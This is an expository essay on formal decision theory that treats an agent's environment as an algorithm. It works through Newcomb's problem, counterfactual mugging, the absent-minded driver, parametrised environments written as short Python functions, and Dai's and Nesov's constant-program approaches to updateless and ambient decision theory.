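# The environment as an algorithm in formal decision theory

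## What a decision problem has to specify

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its available actions, given its beliefs and preferences. Most versions involve working out what would happen if the agent took each action, then comparing the results. A formal theory has to represent what would happen as a mathematical object. One approach, associated with the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is to write the agent's environment as an algorithm, meaning code that uses the agent's choices, or contains the agent's own program, and returns an outcome.

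It is hard to specify what would happen under each available action when the agent is itself a program, or anything else that runs on fixed rules. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) consider a deterministic decision procedure inside a deterministic world, such as an algorithm operating in a simulation. The procedure will select exactly one action, so asking what would happen if it selected another means asking about a computation yielding a result that it does not yield. On its face, this makes about as much sense as asking what would follow if 7 were even. Philosophers call a conditional with a logically impossible "if" part a counterpossible, and they have no agreed account of when one is true.

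*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) gives a reasonable answer to part of the puzzle. Determinism implies that, in one sense of "can", nobody can do anything except what they actually do, but Schwarz argues that this sense is irrelevant to decision theory. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she wants, but a hiker at a junction turns left or right depending on her beliefs and desires, even if physics fixed those long ago. On Schwarz's account, an act is available if some available decision would bring it about, and a decision is available if some variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it.

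A list of the agent's available actions does not specify the outcomes of the actions it doesn't take. Soares and Fallenstein focus on this gap in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). They assume the list and ask how to construct the hypothetical world in which a deterministic part of the environment does something other than what it actually does.

### Actions, states and outcomes

In the ordinary picture of a choice the question does not come up, because the agent stands outside the world it acts on. The picture goes back to Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and takes the form of a table. The rows are actions. The columns are states of the world, exactly one of which is the true one, and which, as Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, explains, are conditions outside the agent's control. Each cell holds an outcome, and each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants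 it. (Savage's own word was "consequences", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*.)

Thoma's example is a choice between living on a boat for a year and staying at home. If the boat is seaworthy, life aboard has utility 200; if not, 20. Home has utility 100 either way. With even odds on the boat, the expected utility of living aboard is 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 20 = 110, so the boat wins. In general

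EU(A) = Σ p(S) · u(A, S),

where the sum runs over the states S, p(S) is the probability of a state and u(A, S) is the utility of the outcome in row A and column S.

Savage identified an action with a function from states to outcomes. The state and the action together determine the outcome, and nothing else about the agent affects it. In his rival theory of 1965, Richard Jeffrey rejected the separation between acts, states and outcomes. He treated the human agent as part of nature and all three as propositions, so what the agent does can be logically and probabilistically connected to the state of the world. Schwarz notes that without such connections it is hard to account satisfactorily for cases in which somebody has predicted what the agent will do.

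Many problems also let the agent see something, called an observation, before it acts. A strategy, also called a policy, is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. With two actions and three observations, there are 2³ = 8 strategies. Choosing an action instead of a strategy can be expensive, as in a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 paper. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly considers releasing a computer virus. The virus will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million, and the researcher will release it only when confident that the agent will pay. An agent that waits for the virus and then picks the cheaper action will pay, so the researcher releases it, but an agent whose strategy is to refuse never sees the virus. If the rows of the table are strategies, "the researcher releases the virus"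 cannot be a column, because the agent's strategy already determines whether that happens.

### Newcomb's problem and the copy Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard case of a predicted agent is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

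| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

In each column, the second row, taking both boxes, is better by 1,000. Yet people who take one box nearly always get a million, while those who take both nearly always get a thousand. Readers of *Scientific American* sent in their solutions, and Gardner printed Nozick's count of the first 148 letters in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of these, 89 favored one box, 37 favored both, and the rest proposed cheating or objected to the problem itself.

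The second problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the opponent is an identical copy of the agent. Both run the same deterministic program, both know it, and they cannot communicate. Each either cooperates or defects, and the agent's utilities, in the version that Soares and Fallenstein use, are these:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

The lower row is again better by 1 in each column. But two of the four cells describe impossible outcomes, because identical programs in identical positions give identical outputs.

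In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the Prisoners' Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. He said the essential features of Newcomb's problem are that the agent's choice has no causal effect on the million and that the million depends on some process capable of predicting the choice, whenever that process takes place. In his view, the best such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of the predicament, and watch what it does. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, a fellow prisoner who thinks like the agent is such a replica.

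Decision theorists have two main ways of evaluating an action. Evidential decision theory averages the action's utility across the possible states, weighting each state by its probability conditional on the agent's taking that action. The action counts as evidence about the state even if it has no influence on the state. Causal decision theory instead weights each state by the probability that it would hold if the agent took the action, counting only the action's causal influence. A state that the agent's choice cannot influence therefore has the same probability for every action.

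Suppose a predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. The evidential value of taking one box is 0.9 · 1,000,000 = 900,000, and the evidential value of taking both is 0.9 · 1,000 + 0.1 · 1,001,000 = 101,000. By Lewis's calculation, taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's reliability is above 0.5005, if value is proportional to money. For the causal values, let q be the probability that the million is already there. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both is worth 1,000 more for every q. The evidential and causal calculations also disagree in the copy problem. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating has a causal value of 2p and defecting has 2p + 1, while cooperating has an evidential value of 2 and defecting has 1.

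Lewis would take the thousand, however reliable the prediction. The usual complaint is that agents who reason this way end up poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the usual reply, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. A causal theorist can even grant that it is rational, before the prediction is made, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational. Soares and Fallenstein describe the same split in the copy problem. An agent that reasons causally and is about to be copied will, if it can, rewrite itself to cooperate with the copy, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Once the copy exists, causal reasoning favours defection. The two camps therefore agree about which rule to adopt in advance but disagree about what to do afterwards.

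Neither evidential nor causal decision theory handles a deterministic agent well. Evidential theory uses probabilities conditional on the action, which are calculated by dividing by the action's probability. A complete enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every action the agent does not take, so the evidential value of those actions is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein consider adding some uncertainty about the action, but object that this can introduce irrelevant correlations. For example, if the agent would take the best action only after a cosmic ray had struck its hardware, then taking that action is evidence of damage. The causal calculation does give a defined value. In Judea Pearl's version, one draws a graph of causes, removes the links from the action's causes to the action, and sets the action by hand. When the agent faces a copy of itself, however,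 this means giving weight to worlds in which one program has two different outputs.

### What the table leaves out

Drawing the table more carefully may not settle Newcomb's problem, because the problem can also be drawn with the columns "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong". Taking one box then yields 1,000,000 if the forecast is right and 0 if it is wrong, while taking both yields 1,000 and 1,001,000, so neither action is better in both columns. Many of the letter-writers preferred this version because its states are probabilistically independent of the action, while the contents of the opaque box are not.

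Nozick had rejected that principle with a good counterexample. A man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in middle age and also produces a tendency toward scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he picks baseball because he reasons that choosing scholarship would be a sign of the gene. Nozick calls this "perfectly wild" because the choice is evidence about who the father was but has no effect on it. Anyone who favours one box must explain why the predictor should be treated differently from the gene.

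Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't specify which of two ways to construct the joint probability of the agent's choice y and the predictor's forecast g. In the first, the agent sets P(y) and the predictor sets P(g | y), the chance of each forecast given each choice. If the predictor is perfect, the agent should take one box and will get 1,000,000. In the second, the predictor sets P(g), and the agent sets a distribution over y that stays the same whatever g is. Here the agent should take both boxes, for an expected 1,000 + 1,000,000 · P(g = one box). These are different games, and in general they are incompatible. For example, if the agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4 regardless of the forecast, the forecast cannot be perfect.

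Wolpert and Benford regard this as a resolution of the paradox. They seem right about the table, since the same four payoffs fit either game. Their resolution is less convincing as a way to end the argument, because each side will say that the story already specifies its own game, one citing the predictor's accuracy and the other citing the fact that the prediction has already been made. Their proof also has an exception that matters for programs. An agent that is certain to take one particular action fits both games, and they remark in a footnote that taking one box is then the better of the two certain choices.

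The missing information is how the forecast comes about. Lewis's replica supplies it: the predictor runs the agent's decision procedure and fills the box according to the result. An environment written as code would contain that step as an explicit line, where a column headed "Forecast: one box" records only the result. Nozick's gene looks different on this test, because nothing in the story runs the son's decision procedure to determine who his father was. (The contrast gets murkier if the gene works by altering the procedure itself.)

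### Programs, proofs and self-reference

A program is a finite text in some programming language, called its source code. A() denotes the output of an agent program that runs without any input, and E() denotes the output of an environment program. Programs with different source code may produce the same output every time, and this can be hard to tell from the source code. For example, Soares and Fallenstein consider an opponent that runs the agent's own algorithm in another programming language or in an obfuscated form.

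Peano arithmetic (PA) is a formal theory of the natural numbers. Its axioms govern zero, the step from n to n + 1, addition and multiplication. They include induction, the principle that every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. A machine can check whether a text is a valid PA proof, so it can search for proofs by trying every text in order of length. PA's statements are only about numbers, but a single large number can encode a finished run of a program, since the run is a finite series of memory states. "A() = 1" then means that some number encodes a complete run of A ending in the output 1. If A does stop with output 1, PA proves it, in effect by writing out the run and checking each step. Claims that a program never stops are harder to prove, and some true ones have no proof in PA.

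An agent that searches for proofs has to handle sentences as data. Kurt Gödel's method was to assign every sentence a code number, which logicians denote by putting the sentence in corner quotes, as in ⌜A() = 1⌝. "PA proves ⌜A() = 1⌝" is then a claim about numbers, so PA can express it. A quoted sentence can also have slots. In Soares and Fallenstein's notation, a program working through actions a and outcomes o can fill in the template "A() = a → E() = o" with a = 3 and o = 10, then look for a proof of ⌜A() = 3 → E() = 10⌝.

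The arrow in that sentence means "if … then" in the mathematical sense. "If P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem takes only the opaque box. Then "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets 1,000" is true, and so is "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets nothing". PA proves both, because it proves that the agent does not take both boxes. The arrow doesn't distinguish between these two sentences the way the everyday "would" does. This is a serious problem for an agent that acts on the proofs it finds, especially given Löb's theorem, which concerns what a theory can prove about its own proofs.

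An agent that reasons about an environment containing itself needs its own source code. Its program cannot include a full copy of itself plus other code, but Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that it doesn't have to. For any computable task T that takes a source text as input, there is a program that carries out T on its own source.

Given the text x of a program that takes one input, let s(x) be the text of the program "run x on the text x". Computing s(x) only requires pasting x into that template. Let g be a program that, on input x, computes s(x) and then performs T on the result, and let e be s(g), the program "run g on the text g". When e runs, g computes s(g), which is e, and performs T on it. The program e therefore rebuilds its full text from the text of g instead of storing a complete copy of itself.

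Soares and Fallenstein use the theorem to show that an agent can work from a description of the environment and a description of its own algorithm. If the environment contains the agent, the agent can store the environment's text as a template with a gap, reconstruct its own source code, and insert that code into the gap.

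## The environment as a function that takes a strategy

A parametrised environment is a function that takes an agent's strategy and returns an outcome. This is simpler than storing the agent's source code in the environment, and the outcome still depends on the agent.

Each object in this design has a type, which specifies what it takes in and what it gives back:

- A strategy takes an observation and returns an action.
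- An environment takes a strategy and returns an outcome.
- A decision theory takes the source code of an environment and returns a strategy.

Preferences are a separate ingredient that ranks the outcomes. To keep the programs below short, they return utilities directly.

A program calls a function when it runs the function on some input and uses the result. The environment calls the strategy wherever something in the scenario depends on what the agent does or would do. Each call passes in an observation, meaning whatever the agent knows at that point, and gets back an action. The environment may make no calls if nothing the agent does matters, one call for an ordinary choice, or many calls. Predicting the agent's act and carrying it out both involve calling the strategy, and they differ only in how the environment uses the action it gets back.

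The design has two rules. The agent's choices may enter the environment only through the strategy that the environment receives, and the strategy may use only the information passed to it in a call. The environment's code is therefore complete before anyone picks a strategy. If the story includes a copy of the agent, the environment represents the copy by calling the strategy again, since including a particular agent's code would break the first rule.

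These rules also separate a strategy, which is an answer to one problem, from a decision theory, which is a method for finding answers. The environment receives only the strategy, so it cannot reward an agent for having particular source code. However, treating the strategy as an explicit input can give a false picture of how the outcome depends on the agent. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles for agents that are part of their own world, denies that such an agent's environment is a function.

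### Solving a problem by trying every strategy

Newcomb's problem takes a few lines:

```
def newcomb(S):
    forecast = S("two boxes")
    opaque = 1000000 if forecast == "one" else 0
    choice = S("two boxes")
    return opaque if choice == "one" else opaque + 1000
```

With one observation and two actions, there are two strategies. Running the program on "take one" returns 1,000,000, and running it on "take both" returns 1,000. The program never returns the other two payoffs in the usual table, 0 and 1,001,000, because both calls in a run pass the same observation to the same function. The program for the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy works the same way. It calls the strategy once for the agent and once for the copy, and returns 2 if the strategy cooperates and 1 if it defects.

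This suggests a simple decision theory that runs the environment on every strategy and picks the one with the highest utility. With k possible actions and n possible observations there are kⁿ strategies, so the search ends as long as the environment always halts. The method requires a finite list of actions. If the problem is "name a number, and that number is your utility", no strategy is best, and unlimited computing power doesn't help.

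The search is far too slow for large problems, but it gives a clear standard for the right answer. The code also specifies which of Wolpert and Benford's two games the agent is playing. Someone who thinks the forecast comes from something other than the agent's strategy, such as the agent's star sign, has to write a different program, in which taking both boxes wins.

### Choosing a strategy before the observation

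In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

```
def mugging(S):
    heads = -100 if S("asked") == "pay" else 0
    tails = 10000 if S("asked") == "pay" else 0
    return 0.5 * heads + 0.5 * tails
```

The call in the first line is the real request, and the call in the second is the prediction. A strategy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, and a strategy of refusing has an expected value of 0. But an agent that compares its actions only after it has received the request and concluded that the coin landed heads will refuse, whether it calculates causally or evidentially, because paying then costs 100 and brings nothing.

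Updateless decision theory is named for how it handles this step. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* explains that the agent does not condition on what it has observed and picks the action, or the probability distribution over actions, with the highest unconditional expected utility. In the original proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, an agent that receives an input X finds every place where the environment's program calls it with X, and chooses the output whose overall effect on the program it prefers.

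That procedure picks an output for one input at a time, which is not always enough. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the labels 1 and 2, and the utility is 10 if they choose different letters from A and B and 0 if they choose the same one. The right answer to label 1 depends on the answer to label 2, and vice versa. A search over whole strategies has four candidates, two of which return 10. Any fixed rule can break the tie, and both copies then follow the same winning strategy.

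In a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the agent's choice can affect what the agent sees. The predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing the large box full, and fills the box only if the agent would leave the $1,000 behind.

| If the large box is full | If the large box is empty | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 1,000,000 |
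| Take both | Take one | 0 |
| Take both | Take both | 1,000 |

An agent that looks first and then compares its actions will always take both boxes, since it can see the extra thousand. Its strategy is therefore the one in the last row, and it never finds the large box full.

Defenders of choosing after the observation can reply that these are answers to different questions. One is which strategy is best to have, and the other is which action is best for someone already looking at a full box. Causal theorists already distinguish these questions in Newcomb's problem, and can accept every number in the table and still take both boxes.

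One argument against this reconciliation is that one should be able to put an agent into a decision problem. "You see a full box, now choose" describes beliefs and available actions but not how the box came to be full. If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would take both boxes can't get into that position, so it seems odd to credit the agent with choosing well there. This argument works for the transparent boxes, but I don't expect it to persuade anyone about the mugging.

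The predictor asks for $100 half the time, whether the agent would pay or refuse, and an agent that cares only about the world it is actually in has a reason to keep the money.

Choosing a strategy in advance also requires a prior, meaning probabilities from before any observation. The figure of 4,950, for example, relies on the even odds that held before the coin landed. Causal and evidential theories can instead work from the agent's current beliefs. The prior is obvious for a coin, but it is much less obvious what probabilities an agent should have assigned before it learned anything.

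### The absent-minded driver

A driver has to pass two intersections that look identical, and cannot remember at the second whether he has passed the first. Exiting at the first gives utility 0, exiting at the second gives 4, and driving past both gives 1.

```
def driver(S):
    if S("intersection") == "exit": return 0
    if S("intersection") == "exit": return 4
    return 1
```

A strategy that returns a fixed action gets 0 for exiting or 1 for continuing. The payoff of 4 is out of reach, because it requires two different answers to the same observation. The driver can do better by tossing a coin. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected utility is

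0 · (1 − p) + 4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p².

Arbital's *Absentminded driver* finds the maximum by setting the derivative, 4 − 6p, to zero. This gives p = 2/3 and an expected utility of 4/3.

To allow this, a strategy has to return a probability distribution over actions, and each call has to sample from it independently. If the driver tosses one coin before setting out and uses the result for both calls, his expected payoff is at most p. Allowing randomness does not change the best strategy in Newcomb's problem. Taking one box with probability p has an expected payoff of 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1.

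If strategies can be random, there are infinitely many to search. But if an environment makes at most n calls to the strategy, its expected utility is a polynomial of degree at most n in the strategy's probabilities. With finitely many observations and actions, this polynomial always has a maximum, so an optimal strategy exists.

The driver's problem has caused a surprising amount of trouble, and according to Arbital the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* devoted a whole volume to it. The trouble starts when the driver reconsiders at an intersection. With p = 2/3 he always reaches the first intersection and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he might give probability 3/5 to being at the first. If he now picks a new probability q for the rest of the trip, he maximises

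3/5 · (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 · (4 − 3q),

and the answer is q = 1/3. A driver who used 1/3 from the start would get only 1. The conflict disappears if he treats his behaviour at the other intersection as fixed at 2/3, since continuing and exiting then both come out at 1.6 and he has no reason to change his plan. The calculation over strategies avoids the argument, because it never uses a probability of being at one intersection or the other.

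Game theorists already had a formal model for problems like this. *SUDT* presents a toy "Simple Updateless Decision Theory" for such problems, and the pseudonymous cousin_it (2014), in *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, recasts it as a game with one player. The game is a tree of moves in which chance decides some branches and the player cannot tell certain points apart. Those points correspond to calls that pass the same observation. Both models assume that somebody has already marked every place where the agent's choice enters, as in a parametrised environment, but a universe given as one enormous program has no such marks.

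### When planning step by step is safe

Most everyday problems don't need a search over whole strategies. Suppose the agent choosing between a year on a boat and a year at home can first have the boat surveyed, at a loss of 10 units of utility. The other utilities and the even odds are the same as before. The agent has two possible actions for each of four possible observations (the initial offer, a good report, a bad report, and no report), so there are 16 strategies.

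The agent can work backwards and get the answer from four small comparisons. After a good report it should take the boat, for 200. After a bad one it should stay at home, for 100. With no report it should take the boat, for an expected 110. Buying the survey is worth 0.5 · 200 + 0.5 · 100 − 10 = 140, more than the 110 expected without it.

Working backwards is safe when every run of the environment passes observations to the strategy in a fixed order, never repeats one, and includes in each observation a record of what the agent saw and did earlier. Nothing after the last call to the strategy then depends on the strategy, so the agent can try each action there, keep the best, and move to the call before. Changing the action at a later call cannot change the chance of reaching an earlier one.

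Newcomb's problem, the transparent boxes and the driver all violate this condition because an observation repeats within a run. The two copies with labels violate it because the second copy has no record of what the first one chose, even though the labels come in order.

In counterfactual mugging, the environment calls the strategy once whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the condition holds. Working backwards then recommends paying, provided the agent gives probability 1/2 to the call being the predictor's simulation. An agent that treats the request as proof of heads overlooks the possibility that it is being simulated. But if the predictor runs its simulation before tossing the coin, the environment calls the strategy twice when the coin lands heads. The condition then fails, although every strategy gets the same utility as before. Whether step-by-step planning is safe can therefore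 depend on the environment's code and not only on the function it computes.

Philosophers discuss the same issue under the name dynamic consistency. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, this means that a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out. The condition holds in the boat problem but fails in the mugging, even for an agent that updates its beliefs by conditioning, knows that it does so, and knows that it will choose rationally at each point. Such an agent would choose beforehand to pay, then refuse once it was sure the coin had landed heads.

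### Similar environments with different inputs

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computable environment. Each environment is a program that reads the agent's actions from an input tape and writes what the agent perceives on an output tape. The program receives no information about the agent except its actions so far. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), Everitt, Leike and Hutter call this kind of model dualistic and say that it is accurate for a program playing chess.

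Counterfactual mugging does not fit this type. On tails the predictor never asks for money, so no record of the agent's actions shows whether the agent would have paid, but the payoff depends on that. Newcomb's problem fits in more than one way, because the modeler can write it as either of Wolpert and Benford's two games. As Everitt and colleagues point out, if a model requires the probability of each outcome given each action, someone must still decide whether those probabilities are causal or evidential.

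AIXI's type also fits badly with a world that contains the agent's body. A program that computes such a world needs extra code to read actions from the tape and insert them in place of the body's outputs. An agent using such a program as its model may expect the inserted actions to keep having effects after its body is gone, as long as the insertion points survive. Without the extra code, every action has the same utility, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another.

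Everitt and colleagues put the agent inside its environment in a different way. Their environment is a probability distribution over a hidden state s, the agent's action a and what it perceives, e. For a single decision it factors as

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a).

In this model, the agent's action is a variable that the hidden state can influence, and the policy is not an input. The agent conditions on its next action in one of the paper's evidential theories and on its whole future policy in another, which means keeping only the histories that agree with the policy. This requires every action to have positive probability, even though the actual policy is deterministic. The paper acknowledges this mismatch and accepts it as a feature of the agent's model.

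In their toxoplasmosis problem, a parasite makes people ill and also attracts them to cats, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting is pleasant but is evidence of infection, so under evidential theory the agent shouldn't do it. In a parametrised environment, the program sets whether the agent has the parasite and then calls the strategy. The strategy returns the same answer, or the same probabilities, either way, so infection and petting can't be correlated for this agent. The author can restore the correlation by passing in an urge to pet the kitten as an observation, but petting is then still the better action with or without the urge. An evidential theorist may object that the type removes the feature that made the problem interesting, but it does force the author to specify how the parasite is supposed to affect a choice.

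*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to the parametrised environment. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. In its Newcomblike decision process, these probabilities also depend on the policy. The motivating example is a self-driving car that other drivers may cut off more often if they know it rarely takes risks, so a policy of careful driving has a disadvantage that a single careful manoeuvre doesn't.

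In one version of Newcomb's problem, a policy takes one box with probability p. Taking one box pays 10 with probability p and otherwise 0. Taking both pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. For any fixed policy, taking both boxes is better by 5, but the policy's expected reward is 5 + 5p, which is highest when p = 1.

The separate inputs for action and policy matter when an agent learns by trial and error. Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, every action it still takes is the best one given that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes meets this condition, so the learner can settle only on that policy, which earns 5 when 10 is available.

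Randomizing can also increase the agent's expected reward. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find the agent. If survival is worth 10 and the agent stays in Damascus with probability p, the expected reward is 20p(1 − p). Choosing either city with certainty gives 0, while choosing each with probability 1/2 gives 5.

A Newcomblike decision process can respond to the policy's exact probabilities, whereas a parametrised environment can only call the strategy and use the actions it returns. The decision process can therefore reward choosing an action with a probability of exactly 1/2, which a parametrised environment cannot do with a limited number of calls. Bell and colleagues mostly assume that rewards change continuously with the policy, partly because a predictor can always estimate the probabilities by sampling. Conversely, the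 absent-minded driver does not fit their framework, because policies take the true state as input and the driver would know which intersection he was at. They leave imperfect memory for future work.

| Environment | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrised environment | A strategy, which it can call on any observation | An outcome |
| Hutter's environment | The agent's actions so far | The agent's next perception |
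| Everitt and colleagues' model | No strategy; the agent's actions are variables inside it | Probabilities of states, actions and perceptions |
| Newcomblike decision process | A state, an action and the policy's probabilities | The next state and a reward |

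## The environment as a program with no inputs

A constant program takes no input, unlike a parametrised environment. The program's code, which contains the agent's code or something equivalent to it, completely determines the outcome. An agent in such an environment has to work out for itself where its choice affects the outcome.

### Dai's world programs

Wei Dai's 2009 proposal, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, starts with a decision algorithm S that has its own source code and receives an input X containing all of S's memories and sensory data. S must return an output Y. Dai asks what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of another output Z.

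Some of the consequences are computational. Any program that calls S with input X receives Y, and one can trace what that program does differently as a result. Other consequences are logical. A program that never calls S may call a different subroutine, S′, which always gives the same output as S, so the choice of Y still affects how the program runs. The link can also be partial, as when S′ returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs.

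Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. Since the agent doesn't know which program that is, S comes with a list of programs P1, P2, P3 and so on that it cares about. An execution history is the full record of a program's run, and a utility function U gives a number to each combination E of histories, one for each program on the list. On receiving X, the algorithm forms a probability distribution P_Y over these combinations for each possible output Y. It then returns the Y that maximises

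Σ P_Y(E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the combinations E. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in another, this reduces to a probability for each program and a separate utility for each run.

The hard part is P_Y. How a given program runs is a mathematical fact, so the agent is uncertain about what follows from code it can already read. Dai had a "mathematical intuition" subroutine compute P_Y but did not say how it would work. He listed uncertainty about mathematics as an open problem, along with how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

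In his version of counterfactual mugging, the payment on tails depends on a function called Omega_Predict, which takes S and the input "heads". The agent's subroutine has to examine that function and judge how much more likely it is to predict payment if S pays. The parametrised version doesn't require this work because the prediction is already written as a second call to the strategy.

Dai's agent can also get the benefit of updating its beliefs without explicitly doing so. Suppose an urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The input is the list of colours drawn so far, and the agent cares about its average score over all possible orders of the balls. After one red ball, its answer affects only the runs that begin with red,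 and in 4/9 of those the next ball is red too. The best answer p maximises

4/9 · log p + 5/9 · log(1 − p),

which gives p = 4/9, the same number that Bayesian updating gives. The agent never sets the probability of the other runs to zero. It ignores them because its answer to this input makes no difference there.

### Three programs for Newcomb's problem

Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) compares three ways of writing Newcomb's problem as code. Nesov took the first from Vladimir Slepnev (cousin_it), who had published *What a reduction of “could” could look like* a month earlier. An output of 1 means taking only the opaque box, and 2 means taking both.

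```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Because agent() is also a constant program, one can replace each of the two calls to it with its code. The calls are therefore not a parameter, and the resulting longer program has no single element that stands out as the thing the agent controls.

While the calls are still visible, there is an easy way to solve the problem. Replace every agent() with 1 and run the program, then replace every agent() with 2 and run it again. The results are 1,000,000 and 1,000, so the agent should take one box. Nesov's second program defeats this method:

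```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Here the predictor runs agent2(), which has the same output as agent() but need not resemble it in any other way. Replacing the visible call leaves the prediction untouched. The third program makes the mistake even more inviting, because it presents the action as an official input:

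```
def world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

Whatever agent() returns goes in as the action. The possible results are these:

| | agent2() returns 1 | agent2() returns 2 |
|---|---|---|
| world3(1) | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| world3(2) | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

An agent that regards the input as the only thing it controls will hold the prediction fixed and compare the two rows. In each column, taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than taking one. But agent2() returns whatever agent() returns, so this agent gets 1,000, when taking one box would have given it 1,000,000.

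Nesov calls this explicit dependence bias. The code of world3 is accurate about how the outcome depends on its input. The trouble is that the outcome also depends on the agent through agent2(), and the input draws attention away from that. His remedy is to plug the agent into the input and forget where the join was:

```
def world3_prime():
    return world3(agent())
```

This is a constant program equivalent to world2(). The agent now has to find all the dependencies from scratch, so it has no reason to favour the one somebody labelled "action".

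Nesov concludes that the agent should use the definitions of the environment and of itself to infer how the outcome depends on its decision. The problem statement should not include that dependence. This goes further than Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, in which a decision can control the environment at points beyond the agent's own location. Discussions of that theory had left open how to find the right dependencies to include in the problem.

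*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) models the disagreement between causal and updateless reasoning as a difference in an agent's components. A Simulator tries to evaluate functions within a limited number of steps. A Correlator searches for proofs of limited length that two functions have equal outputs. An Executive divides the work between them and picks the best action found. The causal agent has a Simulator but no Correlator.

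In world2(), the causal agent cannot finish simulating agent2(), because agent2() is itself simulating the same problem and the simulation would never end. The agent treats agent2()'s output as an unknown, assigns it a probability that doesn't depend on its own choice, and takes both boxes. An agent with a working Correlator can prove that agent2() equals agent(), which leaves only the payoffs 1,000,000 and 1,000 to compare.

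However, the causal agent takes one box in world(), because both calls there are to the same function and it counts both as its own. The proposal's author accepts this in the discussion below it. A causal decision theorist could reasonably complain that this is a poor model of causal reasoning. Lewis argued for taking both boxes because the choice has no causal effect on the million, and renaming the function that the predictor calls doesn't change that.

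### Ambient control and preference

It may seem pointless for an agent to try to control a program whose output is already fixed. Nesov answers that the agent usually can't work out that output before it decides. Statements about its own decision, such as "agent() = 1", have an unusual status, because the agent normally can't infer whether they are true but can make them true by choosing. If it can also show that world2() returns 1,000,000 whenever agent() returns 1, then by choosing 1 it settles both outputs. (Slepnev's algorithm does this by searching for proofs.)

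Nesov named this ambient control. The agent controls the environment through any part whose behaviour follows from the agent's decision, wherever that part is, and the agent's task includes working out which parts those are. The corresponding theory is ambient decision theory. LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* describes it as a variant of updateless decision theory that uses first-order logic in place of Dai's mathematical intuition.

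Ambient control requires only that facts about the environment follow from facts about the decision, which is weaker than what "control" ordinarily means. Two calculators of the same model give the same answer to the same sum, but nobody would say that one controls the other. On this weaker usage, an agent could control parts of pure mathematics. Dai readily accepted this. He suggested that the default setting for a decision theory should be the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically, with the agent optimising whatever parts of mathematics depend on its decisions. Most mathematical facts, such as seven being prime, would not depend on them.

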